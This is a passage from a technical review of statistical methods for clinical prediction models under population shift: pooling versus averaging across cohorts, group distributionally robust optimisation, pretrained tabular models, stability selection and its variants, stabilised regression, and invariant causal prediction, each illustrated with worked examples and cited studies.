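The two cohorts hold 25% and 75% of the severe cases, which gives 0.25² + 0.75² = 0.625. The chance variance of a yes/no outcome at 50% risk is 0.25. Pooling is better until τ exceeds about 3 percentage points, after which averaging is better.

Guan, Parmigiani and Patil (2019), in *Merging versus Ensembling in Multi-Study Prediction*, derive this kind of transition point for least squares and ridge regression, and use simulations to study lasso, neural networks and random forests, for which no simple formula exists. *Multi-Study Boosting* (2022) extends the theory to boosting, which builds a model from many small corrections. If the effects of some covariates vary more between cohorts than those of others, the transition point becomes an interval, with pooling better below it and averaging better above it.

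The choice between pooling and averaging may matter less than these results suggest, because a new cohort's risk also deviates from the typical risk by an amount neither method can predict. If τ is 10 percentage points, that deviation adds 0.01 to the expected squared error of each method. The total is then 0.0166 for pooling and 0.0154 for averaging, which is only 7% lower.

Estimating τ from a handful of cohorts is difficult, so developers can instead compare the two methods directly with leave-one-cohort-out validation. Partial pooling, a Bayesian compromise, uses the data to set the balance between them. Averaging also has the practical advantage of working when hospitals can share fitted models but not patient records.

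### Training on several hospitals

Evidence from intensive care supports training on data from more than one source. In *The Impact of Multi-Institution Datasets on the Generalizability of Machine Learning...*, Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2024) used more than 330,000 stays from four databases in Europe and the United States. They trained neural networks to predict death, acute kidney injury and sepsis, then tested them on databases left out of training.

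AUC fell by up to 0.20 when models trained on one database were tested on others. Training on several databases reduced this drop, and the combined models did about as well as the best single-database model. This is useful because a developer without target data cannot know which single database would transfer best. Training methods designed to improve generalisation made no noticeable further difference.

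### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training on pooled records minimises the average loss, so a small group has little effect on the model. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the largest group loss instead:

minimise over θ: the maximum over k of Lₖ(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and Lₖ(θ) is the average loss in group k, which could be a hospital, a period or a type of patient. If a target population is a mixture of the training groups, its loss cannot exceed the largest group loss. The objective therefore protects against any change in the groups' proportions. It gives no guarantee for a new group or for a group whose risks have changed.

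Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, describe the usual training procedure. It starts with equal weights qₖ for all groups and repeats three steps:

1. Calculate each group's average loss, Lₖ.
2. Multiply each weight qₖ by exp(ηLₖ), where η controls the speed of adjustment, then rescale the weights to add up to 1.
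3. Adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the weighted loss, Σ qₖLₖ.

Groups with larger losses gain weight, so the model improves for them until another group has the largest loss. For example, suppose A, B and C are equally large training groups and the model uses only severity. Ordinary training gives Brier scores of 0.124, 0.188 and 0.178. With η = 10, one update changes the weights from a third each to 22%, 41% and 37%.

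The table shows the results. The third-, fourth- and fifth-to-last columns are the easiest to compare with the best attainable scores in the bottom row.

| Training method | Brier score in A | Brier score in B | Brier score in C | Predicted risk if mild | Predicted risk if severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, pooled | 0.124 | 0.188 | 0.178 | 14% | 54% |
| Group DRO | 0.122 | 0.186 | 0.186 | 10% | 50% |
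| Smallest worst excess | 0.126 | 0.190 | 0.175 | 16% | 57% |
| Separate model for each | 0.122 | 0.186 | 0.170 | varies | varies |

Group DRO ends up giving C no weight. B has the largest loss because its outcomes are the hardest to predict, and no training method can change that. A model that uses severity alone can score no lower than 0.186 in B, and only by predicting risks of 10% and 50%. Compared with ordinary training, group DRO improves the worst score by 0.002 but makes C's score 0.008 worse, and its predicted risks for C are 10 and 20 percentage points too low.

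The third row shows one way to avoid this problem, which is to minimise the largest excess of any group's score over the best score attainable in that group. A group then no longer gets extra weight just because its outcomes are noisy, and all three scores are within 0.005 of the best attainable. However, a developer has to estimate the best attainable score in each group, which is difficult for small groups.

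Group DRO can also be too cautious because it optimizes for a target population made up entirely of the worst group, however unlikely that is. If the group is small, its measured loss may be high by chance. Anchor regression, a causal method, limits this caution by protecting against shifts only up to a chosen size.

A very flexible model, such as a large neural network, can fit every training group almost perfectly, so no group stands out as the worst, even if the model does badly on new cases from one of them. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020) showed in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that group DRO then needs strong regularisation, meaning limits on how closely the model fits the training data. They also proposed adding a constant divided by √nₖ to each group's loss, where nₖ is the group's size, because small groups are easier to overfit. Kim and colleagues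 use this adjustment with a constant of 5.

### Comparisons with ordinary training

Early comparisons on medical records found little benefit from worst-case training. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, tested group DRO and several variations on ordinary training across patient subgroups. They also extended group DRO to let the developer choose which performance measure defines the worst group. With few exceptions, no method did better for every subgroup than ordinary training on all the data. They concluded that further improvement may require more data or a less noisy prediction problem. This kind of noise causes B's high loss in the example above.

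In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness...*, Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) tested robustness over time. They used intensive-care records from MIMIC-IV, a database from a Boston hospital, to predict death, long stays, sepsis and the need for mechanical ventilation. For models trained on patients from 2008–2010, performance declined most on sepsis, where the AUC fell by up to 0.09 in later years.

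They then trained models on data from 2008–2016 and tested them on patients from 2017–2019. Some methods looked for patterns that were stable across the earlier periods, and others also used the later patients' covariates but not their outcomes. Neither approach produced more robust models than ordinary training on the same years. The comparison is fair because ordinary training also had the more recent data, which a developer could use without any special method.

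*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popovic and Schmidt, 2023) makes a broader comparison, using 15 yes/no prediction tasks from areas such as health, finance and education, each with a real difference between the training and test populations. Some robustness methods narrowed the gap between source and target accuracy but also lowered source accuracy, so the smaller gap is not in itself an improvement.

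Gardner and colleagues also found larger gaps where the outcome rate changed more. Part of this relationship may be arithmetic, because accuracy can fall even if every predicted risk is correct, as it does from A to B. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) points out that TableShift mainly compares deep-learning models and general robustness methods. TableShift therefore leaves open whether simpler, interpretable models respond differently to shift.

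These studies predate most of today's pretrained tabular models, and group DRO looks more useful in a recent test on one of them. Kim and colleagues applied it to TabPFN-3, a version of the prior-fitted network TabPFN. Their method clusters the training cases within each outcome class, using the network's internal representation of each case, and treats the clusters as groups, so it doesn't require recorded groups. It then retrains only 8,320 parameters (about 0.016% of the network) that control how much each training case contributes to a prediction.

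| Accuracy (%) | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Mean of groups, before | Mean of groups, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five benchmarks, average | 47.9 | 72.6 | 73.8 | 79.3 |
| Income, within three US states | 66.8 | 71.1 | 79.6 | 79.2 |
| Income, three moves between states | 64.2 | 68.3 | 78.2 | 78.5 |
| Income, Massachusetts to Michigan | 71.9 | 66.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |

The worst-case objective accounts for the improvement on the five benchmarks. When Kim and colleagues retrained the same parameters to minimise average loss, worst-group accuracy was 47.3%, slightly lower than before retraining. The gains from worst-case training were smaller on income prediction, and worst-group accuracy fell when the model was trained on data from Massachusetts, whether it was tested on data from there or from Michigan.

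These gains don't necessarily mean better risk predictions, because each group combines a personal attribute with the outcome itself, such as women with high incomes. If Population A were grouped by severity and outcome, its model would have a worst-group accuracy of 0% even though every risk it predicts is correct, because it never flags the mild cases who go on to have the outcome. A method can raise worst-group accuracy by predicting the rarer outcome more often, which may make its probabilities less accurate. The test therefore does not contradict the medical comparisons, which used patient subgroups and time periods.

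### Choosing a model by its source performance

A simpler strategy is to pick the model that performs best on held-out source data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found that source accuracy strongly predicted target accuracy across many image models and shifts. TableShift shows a similar linear trend for tabular data. Models that are better in the source usually remain better in the target, though nearly all lose accuracy there.

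This makes sense if the populations share much of the relation between covariates and outcome. For example, in A, B and C, A's model has a better Brier score than a model that predicts 18% for everyone. In C, it scores 0.186 against 0.224, despite the conditional shift.

The ranking of models is less reliable when their scores are similar. A model that predicts 15% for mild cases and 60% for severe ones scores 0.126 in A, slightly worse than A's own model. In C it scores 0.174, clearly better than the 0.186 of A's own model. A developer who only has data from A would choose the wrong model for C, and more data from A would not reveal the mistake.

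Real data have similar exceptions. *Accuracy on the Line* reports a weaker link for some artificial image distortions and for a set of tissue images from different hospitals. In WhyShift, the link almost disappeared for the shift between California and Oregon in road accident data.

How developers split the source data also affects which model looks best. *Beyond IID* (2026) introduces BeyondArena, a benchmark that splits datasets at random, by time or by group. A grouped split keeps all cases from one hospital, country or customer together, so the test groups are absent from training. On two grouped datasets, Kendall's tau between the model rankings under random and grouped splits was 0.49 and 0.60, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. If there were no ties, about a quarter of model pairs changed order on the first dataset and a fifth on the second.

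The effect on tuning was smaller. Models tuned on splits by group or time did better on average than models tuned on random splits, but their ranking stayed the same. A developer with several cohorts should therefore use leave-one-cohort-out scores to choose and tune models, and keep another cohort for the final test.

### Pretrained tabular models

Pretrained networks such as TabPFN, often called tabular foundation models, are strong predictors on many ordinary tables, but their pretraining gives no particular reason to expect robustness to shift. Nguyen and colleagues explain that each synthetic pretraining task draws its training and test cases from the same simulated process. The network therefore learns to predict new cases as if they came from the same population as the examples it has received.

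Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine of these models on three TableShift tasks, using default settings:

| Task | Difference between source and target | Training cases | Covariates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting in US elections | Other regions → the South | 37,548 | 380 |
| High blood lead in children | Household poverty | 11,807 | 17 |
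| Repaying a home-equity loan | Outcome rate | 2,220 | 38 |

The reported falls in AUC ranged from 0.003 for voting to 0.060 for blood lead, though the voting results omit two models that needed too much memory. As in earlier studies, models with a higher source AUC tended to have a higher target AUC. On the loan data, though, the source AUCs were all between 0.70 and 0.74, and the two TabICL models had the best target AUCs despite only moderate source results. Source performance was again a poor guide to choosing between similar models.

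The paper describes every result as a fall in AUC, but its summary of the gaps includes some negative values, which would mean a higher AUC in the target. Label shift alone would not change the AUC, so if the AUC fell on the loan task, some other difference between the populations must have contributed. The study has no conventional models for comparison, so it cannot show whether pretrained models are more robust than boosted trees. It also does not measure calibration, so it cannot show whether the pretrained models' probabilities remain accurate.

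Loza and colleagues also compare models by pretraining data. The average fall was 0.019 for models that they class as pretrained on real tables, 0.015 for a mixed group and 0.012 for models pretrained on synthetic tables. These figures can't show whether real or synthetic pretraining gives more robust models, because at least some of the models are mislabelled. The "real" group contains TabFM, which Loza and colleagues themselves describe as trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic datasets. It also contains four versions of TabPFN, which Kim and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues both describe as pretrained on synthetic data.

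Other shifts cause much larger losses. Among the seven ordinary tabular datasets that Nguyen and colleagues used to test their alarm, accuracy fell by 83.5 points on Covertype (forest types) and by 15.6 points on heart disease. It rose on Adult income and changed by less than 5 points on the other four. The AUC range of 0.003 to 0.060 covers only three tasks and is not an upper bound on how badly a pretrained model can fail.

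*Beyond IID* compares pretrained and conventional models more broadly, covering 142 datasets and 11 models, three of them pretrained. The pretrained models were clearly best on half of the datasets, and at least one matched the best conventional model on another fifth. They did especially well on small datasets with random splits. Tuned trees and conventional neural networks did better on grouped data and on datasets with more than 100,000 training cases.

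Dataset size explains part of this pattern, since many of the datasets with splits by time are also very large. When the researchers analysed all the dataset characteristics together, only large size and grouped splits, not splits by time, were significantly associated with a worse rank for the best pretrained model. The result for grouped data is the most relevant to a developer who wants a model to work in new hospitals, although some of the groups are individual customers rather than cohorts.

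Pretrained models' disadvantage on grouped data may be smaller than it appears. The researchers tuned and combined the conventional models but ran the pretrained ones with default settings. TabPFN-2.6 also did substantially better without the benchmark's special processing of grouped data. Bias against pretrained models is unlikely to explain the disadvantage, because several of the researchers develop TabPFN or TabICL.

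One possible remedy is to include shifts in the pretraining, as Drift-Resilient TabPFN does with simulated processes that change over time. When Nguyen and colleagues tried it on their 14 datasets, every harmful shift remained harmful, and the model did measurably worse on three image datasets. Most of these shifts were not changes over time, so the test is weak evidence of how the model handles the gradual drift it was designed for.

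*TAFFY* (Li, Song and colleagues, October 2026) pretrains a model on a wider range of simulated differences. Half of the pretraining tasks draw on two to four related populations. The first is the original simulated population, and each of the others differs from it in one of five ways. Three of these change how cases are sampled, which alters P(Y), P(X) or P(X|Y). The other two change how some of the simulated variables arise, either by fixing their values or by giving them a new relation to their causes.

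The sampling shifts are mild. Their KL divergence from the original population is 0.1, enough to change an even split between two outcomes to about 72% and 28%. For comparison, B's divergence from A is 0.38 on severity alone.

TAFFY had the best average rank on all 11 collections of datasets in its evaluation. Mixing populations within each pretraining task also worked better than giving each population a separate task, which suggests that the network learns something useful when they appear together. But a good rank on these general-purpose benchmarks is not evidence of robustness in a new population. In pretraining, each simulated population makes up the same share of the labelled examples as of the cases to predict, so the network never has to predict for a population that is missing from the labelled examples. This resembles pooling several hospitals' records and predicting for more patients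 from those hospitals.

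## Stability selection of predictors

Some prediction problems have far more possible predictors than patients, such as when a study measures the activity of thousands of genes in a few hundred people. Developers then usually select a few predictors. The selection depends partly on which patients were in the training cohort, and a predictor selected by chance is unlikely to help in other cohorts. Stability selection repeats the selection on many random halves of the training cohort and keeps only the predictors selected in most of them.

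### Why one selection is unreliable

The usual selection method is the lasso, which chooses the coefficients β that minimise

Σ(yᵢ − xᵢβ)² + λ Σ|βₖ|

The first sum is the squared error on the training cases, and the second penalises large coefficients. The lasso sets many coefficients to exactly zero and selects the predictors that remain. A larger λ leaves fewer of them. Ridge regression penalises the squares of the coefficients instead, which shrinks them but rarely makes them zero.

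Small changes in the data can considerably change which predictors are selected. *Robust prioritization of genomic features with stability selection* (Yang, Lu and Wu, 2026) describes an earlier study that used a relative of the lasso to analyze gene activity in rats' eyes. When the researchers in that study refitted the model on random subsets of the data, nearly 80% of the selected genes appeared in fewer than half of the refits.

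One cause of unstable selection is correlation between predictors. If two genes carry nearly the same information, the lasso often keeps one and drops the other, and which one it keeps depends on chance. Another cause is that developers usually choose the λ that predicts best in cross-validation, and a few useless predictors with small coefficients do little harm to those predictions. In *Stability Selection*, Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008) demonstrated this with 115 bacterial samples and 4,088 genes. They shuffled the values of all but six genes among the samples, which broke any link with the outcome, yet the cross-validated lasso still selected 14 of the shuffled genes. *On the Selection Stability of Stability Selection and Its Applications* (Nouraie and Muller, 2024) found that in simulated data, the λ with the lowest cross-validation error gave a stability score below 0.4, where 1 means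 the same selection every time and 0 means no more agreement than random picking.

An arbitrary choice between two predictors may do no harm until the population changes. Suppose an outcome equals the activity of gene G plus noise, each with a variance of 1. Gene H has no effect of its own, but its correlation with G is 0.95 in the source population and 0.5 in the target. These are the average squared errors of models fitted in the source:

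| Genes in the model | Error in the source | Error in the target |
|---|---|---|
| G only | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| H only | 1.10 | 1.95 |
| Both, with equal weights | 1.03 | 1.25 |
| Neither | 2.00 | 2.00 |

In the source population, the model predicts about equally well with either gene, so a small cohort gives the lasso little basis for choosing between them. In the target population, H is almost useless as a predictor. The expected outcome given both genes is the same in the two populations, so this is a covariate shift, but it has the same effect as a conditional shift on a model that contains only H.

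### The algorithm

Meinshausen and Bühlmann's procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a random half of the patients, without replacement.
2. Run the lasso on this half for a range of λ values and record which predictors it selects at each one.
3. Repeat with new random halves, about 100 times in all.
4. For each predictor and each λ, calculate the share of halves in which the lasso selected it. Keep the predictor if this share reaches a threshold π at any λ.

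Meinshausen and Bühlmann suggest a selection-frequency threshold between 0.6 and 0.9. The output is a list of predictors, so developers still have to fit a model using them. When there are more predictors than patients, the procedure takes roughly three times as much computation as tenfold cross-validation.

In the bacterial data, three of the six intact genes stood out from the shuffled ones under the plain lasso, and at least four did under stability selection. All six did when stability selection used the randomised lasso, which varies each gene's penalty at random from run to run. The randomness helps because a useless gene that resembles a useful one is left out of some of the runs.

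Simulations by Yang and colleagues show a larger benefit. With 1,000 patients, 2,000 candidate predictors, 20 of them real, and normally distributed noise, the lasso found all 20 real predictors but also selected about 77 false ones. Stability selection with a 90% threshold also found all 20 and selected about one false predictor.

Stability selection can also exclude correlated predictors because the lasso alternates between them. If it selects G in half of the samples and H in the other half, neither reaches the threshold, and the final model has the largest error in the table above. Meinshausen and Bühlmann mention that this can be avoided by counting how often the lasso selects at least one member of a related group.

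### A bound on false selections

Let p be the number of candidate predictors and q the average number that the lasso selects from a half-sample, counting any predictor it selects at any λ in the range. If V is the number of useless predictors on the final list, its expected value satisfies

E(V) ≤ q² / [(2π − 1)p]

With p = 1,000, q = 20 and π = 0.9, the bound is 400 / (0.8 × 1,000) = 0.5, or an average of at most one false selection per two analyses.

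The reasoning is easiest to follow if the halves come in pairs, each of which splits the cohort in two. A useless predictor has at most a 20/1,000 = 2% chance of being selected in one half. The two halves have no patients in common, so the chance that both select it is at most 0.02² = 0.0004. To appear in 90% of all the halves, a predictor must appear in both halves of at least 80% of the pairs. Since a useless predictor does this in at most 0.04% of pairs on average, the probability that it does so in at least 80% of them is at most 0.0004/0.8 = 0.0005. With 1,000 candidates, the expected number of useless predictors that reach the 90% threshold is therefore at most 0.5.

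This argument rests on three assumptions. The first is that every useless predictor is equally likely to be selected, and the second is that the lasso does no worse than random guessing. Together they justify the 2% figure. The third is that the patients are independent draws from a single population, which justifies multiplying the two probabilities. Meinshausen and Bühlmann concede that the first assumption is stronger than ideal, although the bound held up well in their examples with real data. The assumption fails for a predictor like H, which the lasso selects far more often than an unrelated gene.

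The bound is useful only when there are many candidates. With ten candidates and q = 5, it allows 3.1 false selections, which is too many to be useful. A larger q also weakens the bound, which is again 3.1 with 1,000 candidates and q = 50. But *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) advises making q large enough for the lasso to select all the real predictors.

Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, draw the halves in pairs, as in the argument above, and drop the first two assumptions. But their bound applies to a different kind of error, the selection of predictors that have a low chance of being chosen from a half-sample (2% or less in the example). If the lasso often selects H, selecting H does not count as an error. They also tighten the bound by assuming that the share of pairs in which both halves select a given predictor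 has a single-peaked distribution. With 50 pairs, this lowers the limit in the example from 0.5 to about 0.17.

### Letting the data set the threshold

Meinshausen and Bühlmann report that results vary little for thresholds between 60% and 90%, but the choice of threshold sometimes matters a great deal. Hédou, Marić and colleagues (2024), in *Discovery of sparse, reliable omic biomarkers with Stabl*, used 1,463 blood proteins to predict the severity of COVID-19. A threshold of 30% gave an AUC of 0.85. At 50%, stability selection kept no proteins and the AUC was 0.49, no better than guessing.

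The Stabl method chooses the threshold from the data. It adds artificial predictors unrelated to the outcome, made either by shuffling the values of real predictors among patients or by generating imitations with the same correlations as the real ones. It then runs stability selection on the real and artificial predictors together. From the number of artificial predictors that pass a given threshold, Stabl estimates how many useless real ones also pass, and it uses the threshold with the lowest estimated share of false selections. In a study of pregnancy, it chose thresholds of 35%, 36% and 52% for three types of measurement, all below the range that Meinshausen and Bühlmann suggest.

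### Stable in one hospital, wrong in the next

All these procedures test whether a selection would survive a new sample of patients from the same population, but not whether it would survive a change of population. In the earlier dementia example, every random half of the first clinic's records reflects its habit of prescribing donepezil late, so the lasso would select the prescription nearly every time. The model would still fail at the second clinic. A larger cohort from the first clinic would only make the lasso more certain to select the prescription.

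The bound on false selections does not help here, because it limits only the selection of predictors unrelated to the outcome in the source population, and the prescription is strongly related to it. Hédou and colleagues write that subsampling "mimics the availability of multiple random cohorts", but this is true only of cohorts from the same population. Two newer variants also assume that all cases come from one distribution. *2D Stability Selection* (2026) adds random noise to the covariates to exclude irrelevant predictors that are correlated with relevant ones. *Bayesian Stability Selection and Inference on Selection Probabilities* (Nouraie, Smith and Muller, 2024) combines selection frequencies with expert opinion.

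Pooling several hospitals' records before drawing the halves does not solve the problem, because each half then has about the same mix of hospitals. If a predictor has an effect of 0.5 in a hospital that supplies 60% of the patients and no effect elsewhere, the average effect in each half is about 0.3. A method has to compare the hospitals to detect this difference.

### Testing stability across cohorts

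Stabilised regression makes that comparison. Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, assume that for some set of predictors, the expected outcome given those predictors is the same in every cohort, including future ones. The method looks for such sets in four steps:

1. Take each possible set of predictors and fit a model to it in each cohort.
2. Discard the set if the fitted models differ significantly between cohorts.
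3. Of the remaining sets, keep those that predict best.
4. Average the predictions of the models based on these sets.

A toy model from the same paper shows the benefit and drawback of doing this. The outcome Y equals X₁ plus noise, and X₂ equals Y plus a second noise term and an offset c that depends on the cohort. X₂ could be a symptom score that staff record one point too high in one training hospital (c = 1) and one point too low in the other (c = −1). X₁ and the two noise terms each have variance 1.

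Ordinary regression on the pooled data gives X₁ a weight of 2/3 and X₂ a weight of 1/3. Both predictors are informative in every random half of a large cohort, so stability selection would keep both. Stabilised regression rejects the pair because models fitted separately to the two hospitals have the same slopes but different intercepts, −0.5 and 0.5. It accepts the set containing only X₁ because the two hospitals' models are then identical.

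The model with X₁ alone has an average squared error of 1 in any cohort. The pooled model's error is (5 + c²)/9 in a hospital with offset c, which is 0.67 in the training hospitals, 1 at an offset of 2, and 2.33 at an offset of 4. Dropping the unstable predictor therefore reduces the error only if the new hospital's offset is more than twice as large as those in training. If the new hospital resembles the training hospitals, stabilised regression is less accurate than ordinary regression. X₁ is a cause of the outcome in this example, but the method tests only for stability, which is not enough to establish a cause.

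The number of possible sets doubles with each added predictor, so 30 predictors give more than a billion sets. Pfister and colleagues therefore reduce the candidates to a few dozen predictors and test a random sample of sets. Deng, Mao and colleagues, in *StableMate*, object that this can discard important predictors before the search begins. StableMate reverses the order. It first searches for a set that predicts well in the pooled data, adding and removing random groups of predictors as long as this improves the fit, and then searches within that set for a stable subset. It repeats both searches many times (2,000 in their case studies), each time running a preliminary lasso on a new random half of the data. It labels predictors that appear often enough in the first search as predictive, and uses the second search to class them as stable, cohort-specific or undetermined.

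Deng and colleagues applied StableMate to gut bacteria in eight cohorts of people with and without colon cancer. In the Austrian cohort, *Prevotella copri* was highly predictive but had a very low stability score when they compared Austria with the other seven cohorts. They suggest that the local diet may explain the low score. Resampling the Austrian cohort alone could not have revealed this instability.

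A third approach is to resample patients from several training cohorts. Shukla, Tib and Garg (2026) use it to study gene activity in sepsis in *Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift*. In each of 100 resamples, they rank genes by the difference in average activity between patients who died and patients who survived, and keep the top 100. A gene's stability index is the average of the share of resamples in which it ranks in the top 100 and how consistent the direction of its effect is across those resamples.

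Although the patients come from several cohorts, neither number measures differences between cohorts, so a large effect in one big cohort could still produce a high index. The scale is also odd, because a gene that makes the top 100 only once has a perfectly consistent direction, so its index is about 0.5 out of 1.

| Method | What varies | Which predictors it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Stability selection | Random halves of the data | Those selected in most halves |
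| Stabl | Random halves of the data | Those selected more often than a threshold based on artificial predictors |
| Stabilised regression | The cohort | Those in predictive sets whose fitted model is the same in every cohort |
| StableMate | The cohort, plus random halves for the preliminary lasso | Those that predict well and, within that group, have a stable relation to the outcome |
| Sepsis stability index | Resamples of the combined training cohorts | Those that often have large effects in the same direction |

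Stabilised regression and StableMate can detect only the differences that occur among the training cohorts. If both training hospitals recorded the symptom score in the same way, X₂ would pass the test and then fail in a third hospital that recorded it differently. The test can also miss a real difference when the cohorts are small.

### Results in cohorts left out of training

The evidence on Stabl's selections in new cohorts is more about individual predictors than about accuracy. In *Stabl*, the preprint of the 2024 paper, Hédou, Marić and colleagues (2023) tested the predictors that each method had selected in a training cohort, one at a time, in a validation cohort. The table shows the share that were significantly associated with the outcome in the validation cohort after correction for multiple testing. Elastic net combines the lasso and ridge penalties.

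| Outcome | Stabl | Lasso | Elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of COVID-19 | 100% | 91% | 85% |
| Time until labour begins | 26% | 4–5% | – |

Stabl does better in both studies, but this measure favours short lists, because dropping the weakest predictors raises the share that pass. In the COVID-19 study, the lasso selected 2.7 times as many proteins as Stabl. In the labour study, the validation cohort had measurements for 19 of the predictors in Stabl's model, so 26% means that only about five passed. Stabl predicted the time until labour about as accurately as the lasso in both the training and validation cohorts, so its advantage there is that a clinic would have fewer predictors to measure.

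Deng and colleagues compared accuracy in new cohorts by leaving out one of eight colon cancer cohorts at a time. The data cover 1,200 people and 313 species of bacteria. StableMate's model with only stable species had a significantly higher average AUC than the lasso or a logistic regression on all the species. Its average AUC was slightly lower than a random forest's, but not significantly so.

It is less clear how much of this advantage comes from testing for stability, because StableMate also averages many models, which can improve predictions by itself. The best evidence is the comparison with a version of StableMate that used all the predictive species, stable or not. Restricting it to the stable ones raised the average AUC only slightly, though significantly. The restriction had little to remove, since most of the predictive species in the pooled data were stable and none were cohort-specific.

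Deng and colleagues also report an average AUC of 0.818 for a random forest that used 23 stable species. They selected those species using all eight cohorts, so information from the test cohorts leaked into the selection and this figure is probably too high. The lasso also selected 23 species, which included 20 of StableMate's and gave similar results.

The sepsis study has four cohorts with 936 patients, of whom 248 died. Shukla and colleagues report that signals with a high stability index were more reproducible in the held-out cohort than those with a low index. This shows that the index contains some information, but it is a weak test, because signals selected by the lasso would probably also be more reproducible than the least stable ones. The study does not include a lasso selection for comparison.

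Prediction in the left-out cohorts was poor for all 12 combinations of model and input, with average AUCs from 0.51 to 0.61. These models used all the genes, all the pathways (groups of related genes) or both, so the results do not test selection by stability. Choosing the penalty by leaving out one training cohort at a time raised the AUC of a logistic regression on genes from 0.55 to 0.61, but lowered it from 0.56 to 0.51 for pathways. Two of the four test cohorts are very small. In the smallest, with 9 deaths among 35 patients, the standard error of an AUC near 0.6 is about 0.11, so differences of this size could easily be chance.

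A study of ovarian cancer shows that internal results can be a poor guide to which selection method will work best elsewhere. In *Structured Screen-and-Select for Ultra-High-Dimensional Variable Selection*, Sanyal and Prempeh (2026) compared two ways of choosing genes to predict survival, neither of which is stability selection. Their method, S3VS, repeatedly takes the gene most strongly associated with survival, groups it with the four genes most correlated with it, and runs the lasso within the group. The alternative runs the lasso once on the 200 genes with the strongest individual associations with survival. They added the selected genes to four clinical variables, such as age and tumour stage, and tested the models by cross-validation in one cohort and then in a second cohort. The last column is the Brier score averaged over the follow-up period.

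| Model | C-index, internal | C-index, external | Brier score, external |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical variables only | 0.627 | 0.668 | 0.165 |
| With genes from S3VS | 0.640 | 0.645 | 0.267 |
| With genes from S3VS, one round only | 0.624 | 0.666 | 0.167 |
| With genes from the lasso on 200 | 0.617 | 0.672 | 0.176 |

The models with the best and worst internal C-index swapped ranks in the external cohort. The differences in C-index are small, and there is only one external cohort, so the exact order may be due to chance. The full S3VS model failed more clearly on the external Brier score, which was about 60% higher than with clinical variables alone. Adding genes did not improve the external Brier score for any model.

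S3VS's gene selections were also unstable. No gene appeared in all five rounds of cross-validation, and only two appeared in four. This instability may have contributed to the poor external result, but the study did not test whether more stable selections would have done better. The strength of the final penalty affected performance more than the choice of genes did. With the full S3VS selection, a strongly penalised model had an internal C-index of 0.640, compared with 0.604 for an unpenalised one.

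Stability-based methods have very rarely been compared directly with standard penalised models in external cohorts. Of these studies, only those of Stabl and StableMate include a comparison with the plain lasso in cohorts left out of training. Only the Stabl study includes elastic net, and neither includes ridge regression. That is a serious gap, because ridge protects against unstable selection differently. It keeps all the predictors and tends to spread the weight over correlated ones, much like the model that uses G and H equally. That model's error in the target is 1.25, compared with 1.00 for a selection method that picks the right gene and 1.95 for one that picks the wrong one.

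## Causal and invariance-based methods

Unlike stabilised regression, causal methods offer a possible reason to expect a relation that is stable across the training cohorts to hold in the next one. The causes of an outcome often keep having the same effect when other things change. If smoking damages arteries, it should do so in any hospital, however many smokers the hospital treats.

### Why causes should transfer

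In this literature, an intervention is any outside change in how a variable arises, such as a new prescribing policy. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) starts from a known property of causal models: the distribution of an outcome given all its direct causes stays the same under interventions on any variable except the outcome.

This property limits the worst-case error. Suppose the outcome is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise. A model with the correct weights has an average squared error equal to the variance of the noise, whatever happens to the covariates. With any other weights, interventions on the covariates can increase the error without limit. The causal model therefore has the lowest worst-case error, as Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018) explain in *Anchor regression*. However, it usually predicts less accurately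 than ordinary regression in the training population.

The argument holds only if the covariates include every direct cause of the outcome, no hidden variable influences both the covariates and the outcome, and no intervention acts on the outcome itself. The first condition fails in population C if its higher risks come from unrecorded frailty.

A predictor that is an effect of the outcome can indicate higher risk in one hospital and lower risk in another. Suppose the outcome in Population A is an infection that a laboratory test will later confirm. Staff move patients with signs of infection to single rooms, so 60% of infected patients and 10% of the others are in one when the model makes its prediction. A second hospital has the same patients and the same risks, but it reserves single rooms for people with weak immune systems, so 10% of infected patients and 30% of the others are in one.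 In both hospitals, these percentages are the same whether the underlying illness is mild or severe.

| Patient | Predicted risk (correct in the first hospital) | Actual risk in the second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Mild, shared room | 5% | 13% |
| Mild, single room | 40% | 4% |
| Severe, shared room | 31% | 56% |
| Severe, single room | 86% | 25% |

In the first hospital, adding the room to the model improves the Brier score from 0.122 to 0.096. In the second, the model with the room scores 0.176, which is worse than the 0.148 from predicting 18% for everyone. The model that uses severity alone still scores 0.122.

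### Invariant causal prediction

Developers rarely know which covariates are causes. Invariant causal prediction (ICP), the method of Peters and colleagues, looks for them by comparing cohorts:

1. Take every possible set of covariates, including the empty set, and regress the outcome on it.
2. Test whether the coefficients and the spread of the errors are the same in every cohort. Discard the set if they differ significantly.
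3. Output only the covariates that appear in all the remaining sets.

If each test uses a 5% significance level, the output has at least a 95% probability of containing only direct causes. The set of true causes passes its own test at least 95% of the time, and when it does, no covariate outside that set can be common to all the sets that pass. The guarantee therefore holds however many sets the method tests.

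ICP's guarantee covers only false inclusions, and the output can be empty. In the two-hospital example used for stabilised regression, X₁ causes the outcome Y, and the symptom score X₂ has an offset of +1 in one hospital and −1 in the other. ICP rejects every set that contains X₂. But X₁ has the same distribution in both hospitals, so Y does too, and the empty set passes. No covariate belongs to every remaining set, so ICP's output is empty. ICP could identify X₁ only if the distribution of X₁ also differed between the hospitals.

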